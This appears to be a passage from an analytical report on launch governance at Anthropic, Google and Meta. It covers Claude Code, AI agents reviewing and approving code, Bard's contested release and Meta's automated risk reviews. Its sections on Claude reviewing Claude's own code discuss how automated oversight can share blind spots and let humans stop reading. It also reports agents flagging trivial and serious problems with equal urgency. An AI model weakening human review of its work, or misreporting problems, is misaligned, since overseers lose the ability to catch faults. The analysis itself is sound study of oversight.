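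The regular reviews decide what Labs works on. Mann's account doesn't cover who decides whether a project is ready for customers, and that decision can affect the rest of the company. Claude Design, which came out of Labs in 2026, competes with design software from Adobe and Figma. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Business Insider that Anthropic's tools may compete directly with software its business customers already use. Releasing such a product is the kind of decision Aghion and Tirole think a superior should keep. Labs is itself run by senior people, though. Mann leads it with Mike Krieger, Anthropic's former chief product officer, who reports to the company's president.

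### From a researcher's tip to a product

Claude Code started with a tip from researchers, who told Mann's team in late 2024 that new models looked promising at agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs itself as well as suggesting code. Nobody had begun building the product yet. Mann had only the researchers' impression to go on, and he could have ignored it.

He gave the area to Boris Cherny, who had just joined from Meta. Cherny proposed a tool for analysing code, and Mann told him to aim higher. *Inside Anthropic Labs* (Cuofano, 2026) reports that Mann told him to build for the model that would exist in six months. The tool was barely usable for its first six months, and Cherny used it for perhaps 10% of his own code, so anyone who judged it by what models could do at the time would have had good reason to stop it.

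Engineers across the company took up the prototype, which surprised the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Cherny recalled in Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) that Amodei had asked, "are you forcing engineers to use this?" Staff could have ended the project at this stage by ignoring it. Their enthusiasm was better evidence that the tool was useful than a successful demo, because people don't usually keep using a tool that wastes their time. But programmers at an AI company are probably more willing than most customers to put up with rough AI tools.

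Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025. None of these accounts names the person who approved the release. Amodei evidently knew about the tool and could presumably have stopped it. Calling it a preview also made the release less risky, since customers expect a preview to have faults. Anthropic says Claude Code became a billion-dollar product within six months, helped by better models such as Opus 4, released in May 2025.

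Bloomberg calls Claude Code a side project of Cherny's, which makes it sound like his own idea. Mann says it was an assignment, and that he turned down the idea Cherny came up with himself. Each man may remember his own part best. If Mann is right, Claude Code was less bottom-up than Codex, because a founder chose the area and how ambitious the project should be, although Cherny decided what to build.

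Fortune (2026) reported that people with no programming background were using Claude Code to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. Anthropic responded by launching Cowork, a version for non-programmers, in January 2026. Cherny said his team had built it in about a week and a half, mostly by using Claude Code.

Features that take little time to build are also easier to drop. In *Engineering at AI Speed*, a talk at a 2025 software conference in San Francisco, Wolff used three "war stories" from the Claude Code team to argue that developers should use their own product and be quick to "unship", or withdraw, features that don't work out. In his view, once code takes almost no effort to write, the only advantage left is learning faster than competitors. This argument is good when the harm is small and somebody notices it. The quality problems in Claude Code in the spring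 of 2026 were also easy to reverse, but Anthropic took weeks to find them.

### More output than anyone can read

Claude Code also changed how Anthropic works, because staff began delegating to models much of the work they used to do themselves. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied the effects for the company. They combined employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, staff surveys and interviewers' notes on job candidates with 17 employee interviews.

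The study found that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박, 2026), a Korean summary that sets out the study's definitions. The count covers only sessions that employees started themselves. It includes the hours of each helper agent separately, so ten helpers running side by side for an hour count as ten hours. It also assumes that every employee works 40 hours a week. The ratio therefore measures how long agents were running and does not show that they did six-sevenths of the company's work.

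Commits (saved changes to the code) per engineer rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. To separate the effect of agents from other changes at the company, which had tripled in size in a year, the researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and followed each person over time. Adopters wrote much more code after they adopted agents. The researchers also compared agent-written and handwritten code by the same person, in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and found that engineers deleted or reverted (undid) the two kinds at similar rates.

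The researchers acknowledge that the engineers chose when to adopt agents. An engineer might have adopted them just before starting a large coding project, which would make the agents look more useful than they were. The quality comparison includes only faults that somebody noticed. Anthropic has not published the raw data, so outsiders can't rerun either analysis.

Agents in these sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person, and the researchers concluded that human attention was now the bottleneck. People spent more of their own time on "meta-work", such as planning for agents, monitoring them and reviewing their output. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of sessions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). The article's title, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, is one employee's description of the job.

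Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent may cost very little, and some of the waiting may just be time people take to think before they answer. Hochstein's review also includes a more worrying complaint from an engineer, that agents report trivial and serious problems with the same urgency. People who are short of attention then have to use some of it to work out which requests matter.

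The researchers also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours, and an engineer who spent 40 of them reading would get through less than a tenth of the output. Much of it is probably not worth reading, because the estimate covers everything agents write in a session as well as the finished work. But engineers have to rely on something other than their own reading to decide which parts matter.

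### How Claude went from commenting to approving

Anthropic first responded by having Claude read more of the code. In March 2026 it launched Code Review, in which several agents look for bugs in each pull request. Code output per engineer at Anthropic had grown 200% in a year, and customers reported that people only skimmed many pull requests, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. With the new system, the share of pull requests at Anthropic that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, daily.dev reported. Anthropic told customers that Claude's findings would neither approve nor block a change.

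By October the Claude Code team was giving Claude's findings more force. Wang and two colleagues (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describe the process for a product whose code is about 90% Claude's own work:

1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change before anyone opens a pull request.
2. Automated tests, Claude's code review and a separate security review follow. A failed test or an unresolved finding blocks the change.
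3. A classifier estimates the risk and requires approval from two people, one person or nobody. Some parts of the code always need a person.
4. Anthropic's own staff get the change first, and it then goes out to users gradually, while the author and an engineer on call watch for trouble.

A change that nobody approved therefore doesn't reach most users as soon as it enters the codebase. The approach is also a fairly pure example of sorting changes by risk, which DORA favours. The team wants most pull requests to need no more than one person, who can be the author, without any increase in reverts or incidents.

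From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The lower share is encouraging, but the total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes, and users are affected by the number of faults rather than the percentage. The before-and-after comparison also doesn't show whether the lower share came from a better review process or a better model writing the code.

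On 23 November Anthropic began offering customers a similar system, Claude Ship, described in its *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026). The first agent, Code Review, looks for problems. The second, PR Steward, fixes failed tests and responds to reviewers' comments, but Anthropic designed it not to approve or merge anything. The third, Claude Approvals, follows a policy that the customer's team writes and stores in a file alongside the code. The policy can let Claude approve routine changes by itself and require a person's sign-off for others. For example, it might let Claude approve corrections to the documentation but send anything involving payments to two engineers. GitHub had already let its Copilot assistant approve pull requests in September, according to KIberblick's *Claude Ship* (2026).

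Under such a policy, people decide once about a whole class of changes, before they have seen any of them. This saves a lot of attention, and a written rule is easier to inspect than a reviewer's habits. But a badly worded policy can let through many bad changes where a careless reviewer would let through one, so a sensible team would require a person to approve any change to the policy file.

### What a person's approval is worth

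Requiring a human to sign off on every change would not bring back the old kind of review. Suppose an engineer used to spend an hour a day reviewing five changes, at 12 minutes each (invented figures again). If the number of changes grows fivefold, as commits per engineer did at Anthropic, the same hour leaves 2.4 minutes for each. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded superior approves proposals without looking into them, and most engineers in this position would probably do the same.

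Wang and colleagues therefore have a point when they call "did a human read the code?" an "imprecise proxy" for whether the right check has caught what could go wrong. But their target of having one person look at a change is weaker than it sounds, because that person can be the author. If Claude wrote the change, the author's review has some value, since the author may be the first person to look at it critically. However, nobody else has to look at it, and the author wants it to go in.

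An approval can also establish who is responsible for a change. One of the team's rules is "You land it, you own it". The rule works best when the owner knows what has happened, but on this team the owner may find out late. O'Reilly describes an issue that one employee had not got round to fixing. A colleague's Claude found and fixed it, and the employee found out only when her own Claude detected the change.

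According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the code any more. In an earlier company study, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, most employees thought they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, but without practice they might lose the technical skills they needed to supervise the rest. Anthropic has also been hiring fewer juniors, whose share of new technical staff fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% later. It may find it harder to replace the experienced people whose judgment it now relies on.

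### Claude checking Claude

Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the tools they describe. The announcement of Claude Ship repeats the figures on merged and reverted changes as a selling point. Outsiders have published much less, and the most useful criticism comes from a programmer who blogs as paddo.

paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, likes most of the Claude Code team's process but objects that every automated reviewer in it is Claude. When several agents vote on whether a bug is real, they may all have the same blind spot. This is the problem of a reviewer who sees only what the team saw, and adding more copies of the reviewer does little to fix it.

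paddo's own practice is to have a model from another company review code after Claude has done so. In 51 such reviews, the second model found a serious bug 29 times. One of the bugs counted a refund twice, and another let one user read someone else's files. The numbers are rough, as paddo admits. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and a single large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some code had changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong, and Claude was the judge of that.

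The logs also include no second review by Claude for comparison. Such a review might have caught some of the same bugs, though a separate test by paddo suggests that Claude would often have missed them again. On one programming task, Anthropic's Opus model failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

The Claude Code team tests its reviewer by turning every past incident into a test case, and drops any change to the reviewer that doesn't improve its score. After one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review between agents overnight, the team made the reviewer stop after three rounds and ask the author to rethink. The incident tests should stop Claude from missing the same fault twice, but they can't cover faults that nobody has noticed yet.

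## Google's launch reviewers and the release of Bard

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google already had its own chatbots but had kept them from most of the public. It announced Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of an April 2023 New York Times report. It had offered another, LaMDA, to a small number of people. Google therefore sped up its launches by loosening its existing reviews. Many of the people who described those reviews to reporters were unhappy with the changes, whereas most accounts of launches at OpenAI and Anthropic come from people who liked their company's system.

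### Reviews before ChatGPT

The most senior review body was the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of executives. Its members included Jeff Dean, the head of research and AI, and Kent Walker, the chief legal officer (Grant, 2023, *Google Calls in Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). A separate Responsible Innovation group, led by Jen Gennai, had the job of upholding the company's AI principles.

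Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary, according to *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Insurance Journal's reprint of Bloomberg's investigation. Gennai's team had to review research on sensitive subjects such as biometrics or children, and Google Cloud had its own process. Research papers also needed a review, so a paper about language models had to be reviewed even though a product built on one might not be. In 2020 Google blocked a paper by its ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell on the risk that large language models could produce abusive or discriminatory language. In January 2022 it refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi publish a paper on the models' security and privacy risks.

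Caution also slowed Google's own engineers. A former employee told Bloomberg that engineers could struggle to get access to the company's most advanced models, and often started by playing with other companies' models instead.

Google may have been wrong to hold back Meena, but it's hard to tell. ChatGPT's success showed that people wanted a chatbot, which Google might have offered them first, but not that Meena was safe enough to release in 2020. A company that blocks a release rarely finds out what would have happened, so its reviewers seldom learn whether they were right.

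### The green lane

In December 2022 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red". Google planned to unveil more than 20 AI products in 2023, according to slides that the New York Times reviewed.

To release these products, Google set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", which pushed the staff who check whether technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. Google also intended to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept and to find ways for the teams building AI to conduct their own reviews.

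These changes affect a launch in different ways. A faster review may be just as good if most of the old delay was time spent in a queue. Letting a team review itself removes the outsider who might have caught what the team missed. Accepting more risk can let a bad product through even if the reviewer is independent and has plenty of time. Grant gave no figure for how many products used the green lane, so it isn't clear how much difference it made. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), citing the same Times report, described the green lane as something Google had proposed.

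Google sped up its reviews for Bard, the chatbot it was building to compete with ChatGPT. Victor reported in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that managers told staff to work at "Bard speed". Legal reviews of new features could start and finish in a day, and features that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week.

Google also lowered its standards for some products. For a planned demonstration of a search engine with a chatbot, Google prioritized accuracy, safety and getting rid of misinformation. For other products, it would only try to curb toxic, dangerous or false output, not prevent it.

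Gennai told her group something similar in December. Google scores each product's readiness in several categories, and engineers still had to reach 100% in some, such as child safety. But she suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, because Google needed to release products faster. Different harms can reasonably have different requirements, but Bloomberg's account includes no new evidence that bias did less damage than people had thought.

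### How the assessment of Bard changed

Shortly before the release, Google asked employees to test Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly have led to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving could kill or seriously injure someone. In February an employee posted an internal message that began "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

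In March two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's release. They believed that Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements and was not ready despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March.

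Gennai gave the Times a different account of her edits. She said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to give a view on whether to proceed. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added more risks and harms to the document. She also said the decision wasn't hers alone. She had sent the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She gave the same explanation to Business Insider for its article *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023).

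Much of this is compatible with the reviewers' account. A person can lengthen a list of risks while describing each risk as less serious. Without both versions of the document, an outsider can't tell whether Gennai corrected errors or softened accurate warnings.

Calling Bard an experiment is a weaker defence. A limited launch can justify more risk, but it's no reason for the leaders not to hear that two reviewers thought the risk was still too high. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided by December that the public might forgive the faults of new products if the company called them "experiments". The label therefore came before the reviewers' assessment, although Google told the Times it had made the launch a limited experiment because of its internal debates.

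The edits may not have changed the outcome. After ChatGPT came out, Walker told the Advanced Technology Review Council that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI, and asked its members to fast-track projects. Gennai, who was there, summed up Walker's message in a recording as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards. But leaders who had heard Walker's message would probably have launched Bard even if they had seen the reviewers' recommendation. Some employees also thought that Google had done enough checking and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

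### Whether reviewers can block or only advise

Google could launch Bard over the objections of Gennai's reviewers, so they could influence the decision only through what the leaders read or heard.

Advisers in Bain's scheme give their judgment, but by Gennai's account her reviewers were supposed only to list possible harms, without giving a view on whether to launch. This rule can be sensible, because a specialist in harms may not know what the company loses by waiting, but it is safe only if the leaders know about it.

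Suppose, using invented figures, that the leaders think 20 in every 100 launches like this one are bad, and that their reviewers object to 70% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. The reviewers then object to 14 bad launches and 8 good ones, and don't object to the other 6 bad launches and 72 good ones. The last column of the table gives the break-even ratio from the earlier example, which is the harm from a bad release divided by the benefit of a good one. The leaders should not launch if the actual ratio is higher than the break-even ratio.

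| What the leaders hear | Chance that the launch is bad | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation to block | 64% | 0.6 |
| No verdict, and they know reviewers may not give one | 20% | 4 |
| No verdict, which they take for approval | 8% | 12 |

Leaders who mistake the missing recommendation for approval would launch even if a bad release would lose ten times what a good one would earn. If they had seen the recommendation, they would not launch even if the potential loss and gain were equal. Deleting a recommendation can therefore mislead leaders more than never asking for one. The Times and Bloomberg reports do not show whether Google's leaders knew that two reviewers had wanted to stop Bard.

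Gennai said she did not make the final decision, but she controlled much of what the decision-makers knew. This gave her some of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, as it does any manager who summarises other people's reviews for a busy executive.

Google's rules for releasing open-source code leave less room for this sort of dispute. According to Google's *Getting Approval*, an employee opens an entry in a launch-tracking program, requests a review from each approver and waits for approval. Switching an approver's setting, called a "bit", to "FYI" apparently means the approver only needs to know about the release. Employees may not do this unless someone specifically tells them to. The patents approver is on FYI by default. Anyone who opens the entry can therefore see whose approval the release needs.

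Under these rules, the employee's manager decides whether the project is okay to release, because the central open-source office often lacks the context. Larger launches may go to a director or vice president. Other reviewers check for licence, patent and privacy problems, and anything involving machine learning also gets a review against Google's AI principles. Some teams that publish sample code for an existing product can give the engineering approval themselves. These rules are weak evidence of how Google launches Gemini products today, because they apply only to open-source code and the page still includes instructions for 2020 interns.

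Written rules also need someone to enforce them. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot about six weeks before Google released Bard, and five current and former employees told the Times that Microsoft had not consistently enforced its guidelines on responsible AI. Natasha Crampton, who ran the office that wrote the guidelines, replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing. In March 2023 another Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, wrote in an internal email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. This is Bezos's argument about two-way doors. It works for a confusing menu, but a later fix doesn't help a diver who has already followed a chatbot's bad advice.

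Advisers may stop looking hard for problems if leaders routinely ignore them. Google's ethics staff told Bloomberg that they had instructions not to get in the way of the generative AI tools, and that speaking up had become futile. If they were right, Google was still reviewing its products but learning less from the reviews.

### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google later changed Bard's name to Gemini. In spring 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that describes a model's risks, limitations and safety checks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released three months earlier, didn't have one either, according to Techsoma. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google was "still trying to determine the right way to put these models out" and to get the most useful feedback.

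Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks after releasing the model. An AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome", Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025).

The late card shows that Google was willing to release a model before its public safety document was ready, but not that it tested the model late. Google may have finished its tests before the release and been slow to write them up. Still, for those weeks people outside the company used the model and could not read what Google had found. Doshi's answer doesn't really explain the delay, because a company can publish what it already knows about the risks while it collects user feedback.

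### How Google Labs starts and stops products

In April 2025 Google replaced Sissie Hsiao, who had led the effort to build Bard, with Josh Woodward, according to *Google Gemini is shaking up its AI leadership ranks* (Albergotti, 2025). Woodward already ran Google Labs, which develops and tests new AI products, and kept that role.

Woodward said on Lenny's Podcast in October 2026 that good ideas rarely come from meetings held to produce them, according to Huxiu's *Google Labs负责人Josh Woodward称AI产品创新需小团队快速验证，大团队可能拖慢进度* (2026), a Chinese version of the interview. In his experience, they come from a few people who are obsessed with something and build it, often at a weekend or on holiday. Labs keeps a list of things that AI can almost do, and considers starting a project when one of them becomes possible. It also has a document of 82 predictions about the future, at least 90% of which Woodward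 expects to be wrong.

One of Labs' best-known products is NotebookLM, which helps people understand documents they give it. Woodward remembered two team members coming to him around 6:30 one evening and insisting that he listen to a recording of two AI hosts discussing a debate in the British Parliament. The hosts made the debate entertaining. The team decided to build on the idea, and the AI-made podcasts became NotebookLM's most famous feature.

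Managers had still helped to choose who was on the team. Steven Johnson, the product's editorial director, said on Google's own podcast that Woodward and a colleague, Clay Bavor, had brought him into Labs. Similarly, Mann gave Cherny the area that became Claude Code. The people doing the work come up with the idea, but a leader influences which ideas are likely by choosing those people.

Labs tests an idea with two or three people for 50 to 100 days, so a failed test uses 100 to 300 person-days. In an earlier interview, Tune In to Leadership's *Josh Woodward on Google's AI Revolution*, the interviewer put the starting size at five to seven people. One team shipped Flow TV in 86 days, according to Yang (2025). Early on, Woodward pays more attention to whether people's eyes light up at a prototype than to usage figures. Measures such as customer acquisition cost matter later.

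Labs gets excited when an early product has 10,000 monthly users, while Gemini has more than a billion. A fault that harms one user in 100,000 would probably harm nobody using the Labs product but about 10,000 people using Gemini, so it makes sense to let Labs launch with lighter checks. But an experiment can become popular before anyone has reconsidered the checks. NotebookLM was still experimental when its podcasts went viral, according to Sequoia Capital.

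Woodward said teams usually know that a project is failing before their leaders do, and he gave an example from Gemini. The day before the interview, early data had shown that users weren't responding to a feature the team had been excited to release. The product manager said they shouldn't launch it because it wasn't good, and Woodward thanked her. nextbigwhat's *Google Labs VP* (2026), an English summary of the interview, describes this as the product manager's decision. It might equally have been advice that Woodward accepted, since the two would look the same if he agreed with her.

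The story is good evidence that a Gemini team can decide against a launch. It is much weaker evidence about who has to approve one, and the most capable models are also subject to Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, regardless of the product team's views. The product manager also didn't face the same resistance as the Bard reviewers. She objected to a single feature that users didn't like, while they objected to a product that the chief executive was pushing to release.

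## Meta's automated risk reviews

At Meta, risk assessors had to approve a product change before it could reach users. This gave them more power than Google's reviewers, who could object to Bard but couldn't stop it. In 2025 Meta began replacing most of these human reviews with a questionnaire and an automated decision. The new process covers product changes in general, and Meta has a separate framework for its most capable AI models.

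### From reviewers to a questionnaire

For years, people at Meta had examined new features for possible harm, such as violating users' privacy, endangering minors or spreading misleading content. In May 2025 the broadcaster NPR reported on internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. The plan covered updates to Meta's algorithms, new safety features and changes to how people may share content, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for product, had told staff in March that the company was "empowering product teams".

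A slide that NPR saw describes the procedure:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases it receives an "instant decision", which identifies areas of risk and sets requirements for dealing with them.
3. Before launching, the team verifies that it has met the requirements.
4. People review a project by hand in some cases, including when it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback.

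Manual review used to be the default. By NPR's account, the product team now decides whether its project gets one.

On the slide, the instant decision is a list of conditions, and the team itself confirms that it has met them. The team therefore gives the last approval before a typical launch, which makes this a delegated launch. EMARKETER instead describes the instant decision as a ruling on whether a project can go ahead.

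A team can give a wrong answer on a risk questionnaire while believing it is true. Facebook, as Meta was then called, promised parents that children using its Messenger Kids app could talk only to contacts the parents had approved. From June 2018 to July 2019, a coding error on Android phones let some children join group chats with people their parents hadn't approved, according to the 2023 *Order to Show Cause* from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law. The team would presumably have written on any questionnaire that the app enforced the parents' choices, and a human reviewer who read the form would have believed it. Automated tests of the product are better at catching this kind of fault, and Meta says in its *Privacy progress update* that it runs continuous compliance checks.

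### Who makes the decision

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said, according to *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy. Sherman confirmed some of NPR's reporting on how the reviews would use AI, but said that people had written the rules in advance and that the system applied them so that nobody had to remember to. If the system flags an issue, or no rule covers it, a person takes over.

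Sherman and NPR mostly agree about how the system works but disagree about what to call it. When people write a rule, they decide for a whole class of products, much as Anthropic's customers do when they tell Claude which code changes it may approve. The system then selects the rules that apply to a particular product. If it selects the wrong ones, the product gets the wrong conditions, even if the rules are good.

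Sherman's account and the slide may also differ on the last step. In his example, a product goes through a set of written rules on deleting data and then a final human review. The slide shows no such review for most projects. His example was hypothetical, so it's weak evidence that every product got one.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions". The documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Both can be true, because a change in a sensitive area can be low-risk, such as a new button colour in teenagers' accounts. The 90% figure isn't alarming in itself, since most changes to any large product are minor. The risk depends on which changes are wrongly included in the 90%, and Meta does not appear to have published its definition of low risk.

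### Objections from former employees

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't primarily judge them on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. He thought automation could improve the reviews but would lower their quality if Meta took it too far.

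Another former employee called the faster reviews almost "self-defeating", saying that outsiders examine every new Meta product closely and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable. She said people can only do so much in a given time and that automation could cut duplicated work, though she still wanted humans to check the system.

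Better software would not fix the incentive problem Krieger raised. Meta says privacy is now a core part of how it evaluates engineers, which should help. But a team usually gets credit for a launch immediately, while a privacy problem may take months to appear and may be hard to trace to one team's answers.

Meta also replied that it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. This resembles contingent delegation, which works less well for privacy than for faults a company can fully undo, because withdrawing a feature doesn't make people forget the private information it showed them.

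### What the Federal Trade Commission requires

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Meta to conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. The order followed from the settlement of a case in which the FTC accused Meta of breaking the terms of a 2012 agreement. The review must assess the risks to users' information, the safeguards, and whether users get enough notice and, where necessary, give consent. Meta must also record the result, such as approval, approval with conditions, or rejection.

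If a change presents a "material" risk, Meta must write a longer report, in which it lists any known safeguards it decided not to use and explains why. The order's examples include completely new products, products directed to minors, and products involving health, financial or biometric information. Every quarter, Meta's compliance officers must send these reports and a list of all privacy decisions to the chief executive and an independent assessor. Mark Zuckerberg must certify that the company is complying, which exposes him personally to civil and criminal penalties, according to an FTC fact sheet.

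The order leaves Meta a lot of discretion over the reviews. The order's rules for privacy reviews don't require a person to conduct them, and Meta must take account of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods". Automating the reviews therefore doesn't seem to violate the order, as long as they still assess what it requires. The rules also refer to a "decision or recommendation", which seems to allow an advisory review as well as a sign-off. Meta also makes the first judgment about whether a risk is material.

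The order also covers less than Meta's own reviews do. It protects the "integrity" of users' information, meaning that nobody should destroy, corrupt or falsify it without authorisation. Inside Meta, an integrity review deals with matters such as violent content and the spread of falsehoods. This order would not stop Meta from abandoning those reviews altogether. (Other laws might, particularly in the European Union, where Meta's Irish headquarters keeps control of decisions about products and user data.)

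The FTC had been dissatisfied with Meta's privacy programme even when people did the reviews. In its first report, covering October 2020 to April 2021, the independent assessor found that the programme needed substantial additional work. The findings on privacy review are redacted in the published version of the FTC's 2023 document, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem was in that process. The FTC proposed to bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme had no material gaps.

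That proposal has not taken effect. Meta argued that only a federal court could revise the settlement. A judge rejected this argument in November 2023, but an appeals court reversed the ruling and sent the case back, according to MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*. In April 2026, the US government asked the court to deny Meta's renewed motion to stop the FTC from reopening the case, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

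### Fewer reviewers

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which drew on a New York Times report. Insiders said most of those leaving had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. From then on, AI would review low-risk updates and people would audit them later. People would still review anything with "high or novel risk".

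According to Futurism's *Risky Business*, Protti wrote in a memo that technology could now handle many routine decisions, which freed staff for the most complex ones. He also wrote that Meta no longer needed as many roles in some areas. Meta therefore used at least part of the saving from automation to employ fewer reviewers, rather than to give the same reviewers more time for each difficult case.

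By March 2026, AI was doing more of the review process. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) wrote that AI can fill in key documents in advance, find the relevant requirements, and scan proposals and code for problems during product development. In most cases, AI does a "first pass" and experts check it for accuracy. Protti didn't say whether experts check every project or only a sample, or whether they always do so before launch.

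Meta reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, using hundreds of reusable requirements. One requirement might be that a product must delete a user's data within a certain time after a request. If the requirements don't cover a new product, as with some AI features, Meta sends the critical decisions to senior experts and turns their answers into new requirements.

### One feature, two honest descriptions

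This system depends on someone recognising that a project is novel. The product team supplies much of the information for that judgment, so it has some of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over whether anyone examines its work. The team can use that authority badly even without lying.

A hypothetical feature called Reconnect detects when someone who normally posts and replies a lot has almost stopped, and sends a few close friends a notification such as "You haven't heard from Sam lately". The team could answer a questionnaire about it in two ways.

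| Question | Answer that makes it look routine | Answer that makes it look novel |
|---|---|---|
| Does it use new data? | No, the app already records activity | No, but it draws a new conclusion from the data |
| Does it share information about a user? | No, friends can already see Sam's posts | Yes, it points out a change they may have missed |
| Does it involve health? | No, it only counts posts and replies | Possibly, because people often go quiet when they are ill or depressed |
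| Is it directed to minors? | No, it is for everyone | Not specifically, but many teenagers will use it |

All of these answers are defensible. An engineer who thinks of Reconnect as just another notification will give the routine answers, while someone who has left an abusive partner would probably think of the others first.

If the team gives the routine answers, it might receive two standard conditions, which are to let people switch the notifications off and to delete the activity counts after a set period. It meets both and launches. Neither condition protects Sam much, because Sam doesn't receive the notification and may have gone quiet to avoid one of those friends. If the team gives the other answers, the project goes to experts, who might let Sam opt out or remove the feature from teenagers' accounts. Reconnect could still launch, probably a little later.

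The same judgment affects what Meta sends to Zuckerberg and the assessor. If Meta considers the risk material, they get a report on Reconnect with the reasons for rejecting other safeguards. Otherwise, Reconnect is one line in a quarterly list, which would have about 5,400 lines if each of Meta's 1,800 monthly reviews produced one privacy decision.

Failing to send Reconnect to the experts also affects later products. Their decision could have become a requirement for any feature that draws a conclusion about one user and shows it to another. Without that requirement, the next team with a similar idea can cite Reconnect as a precedent, and its feature will look even more routine.

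Having AI fill in the forms solves only part of the problem. A system that reads the code can correct the answers when a team forgets which data its feature uses. But the two sets of answers about Reconnect agree on what the code does and differ on what it might mean for Sam. A good model would probably identify his situation if it were told to look for reasons to call the feature novel. Meta has not said whether it uses AI with such an instruction.

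### Checking how projects get sorted

Random audits are a poor way to find individual projects like Reconnect. Suppose that out of 1,000 changes (invented figures again), 100 are novel, and teams describe 20 of those as routine. Those 20 and the 900 routine changes make up 920 automated decisions, and a random audit of 50 would include about one of the 20. Audits are still useful for estimating how often the sorting goes wrong, but only if the auditors look beyond the questionnaire. Auditors who see only the team's answers will tend to agree that the project was routine.

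Meta could instead have someone outside the team read a short description of each project, with the right to send it for manual review. If this reader recognises 70% of the novel projects that teams have called routine, the number missed falls from 20 to 6. If the reader also sends 5% of the routine projects by mistake, manual reviews rise from 80 to 139. At 15 minutes each, reading the descriptions of all 1,800 projects a month would take 450 hours, or about three people's full-time work. The extra manual reviews would probably cost more than the reading.

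Another option is to sort projects by facts that leave less room for interpretation, such as whether people under 18 can use the feature or whether it tells one user something about another. Either fact would send Reconnect to a human reviewer. But rules this simple would also send reviewers many trivial changes, and teams would soon learn to design features to avoid triggering the rules.

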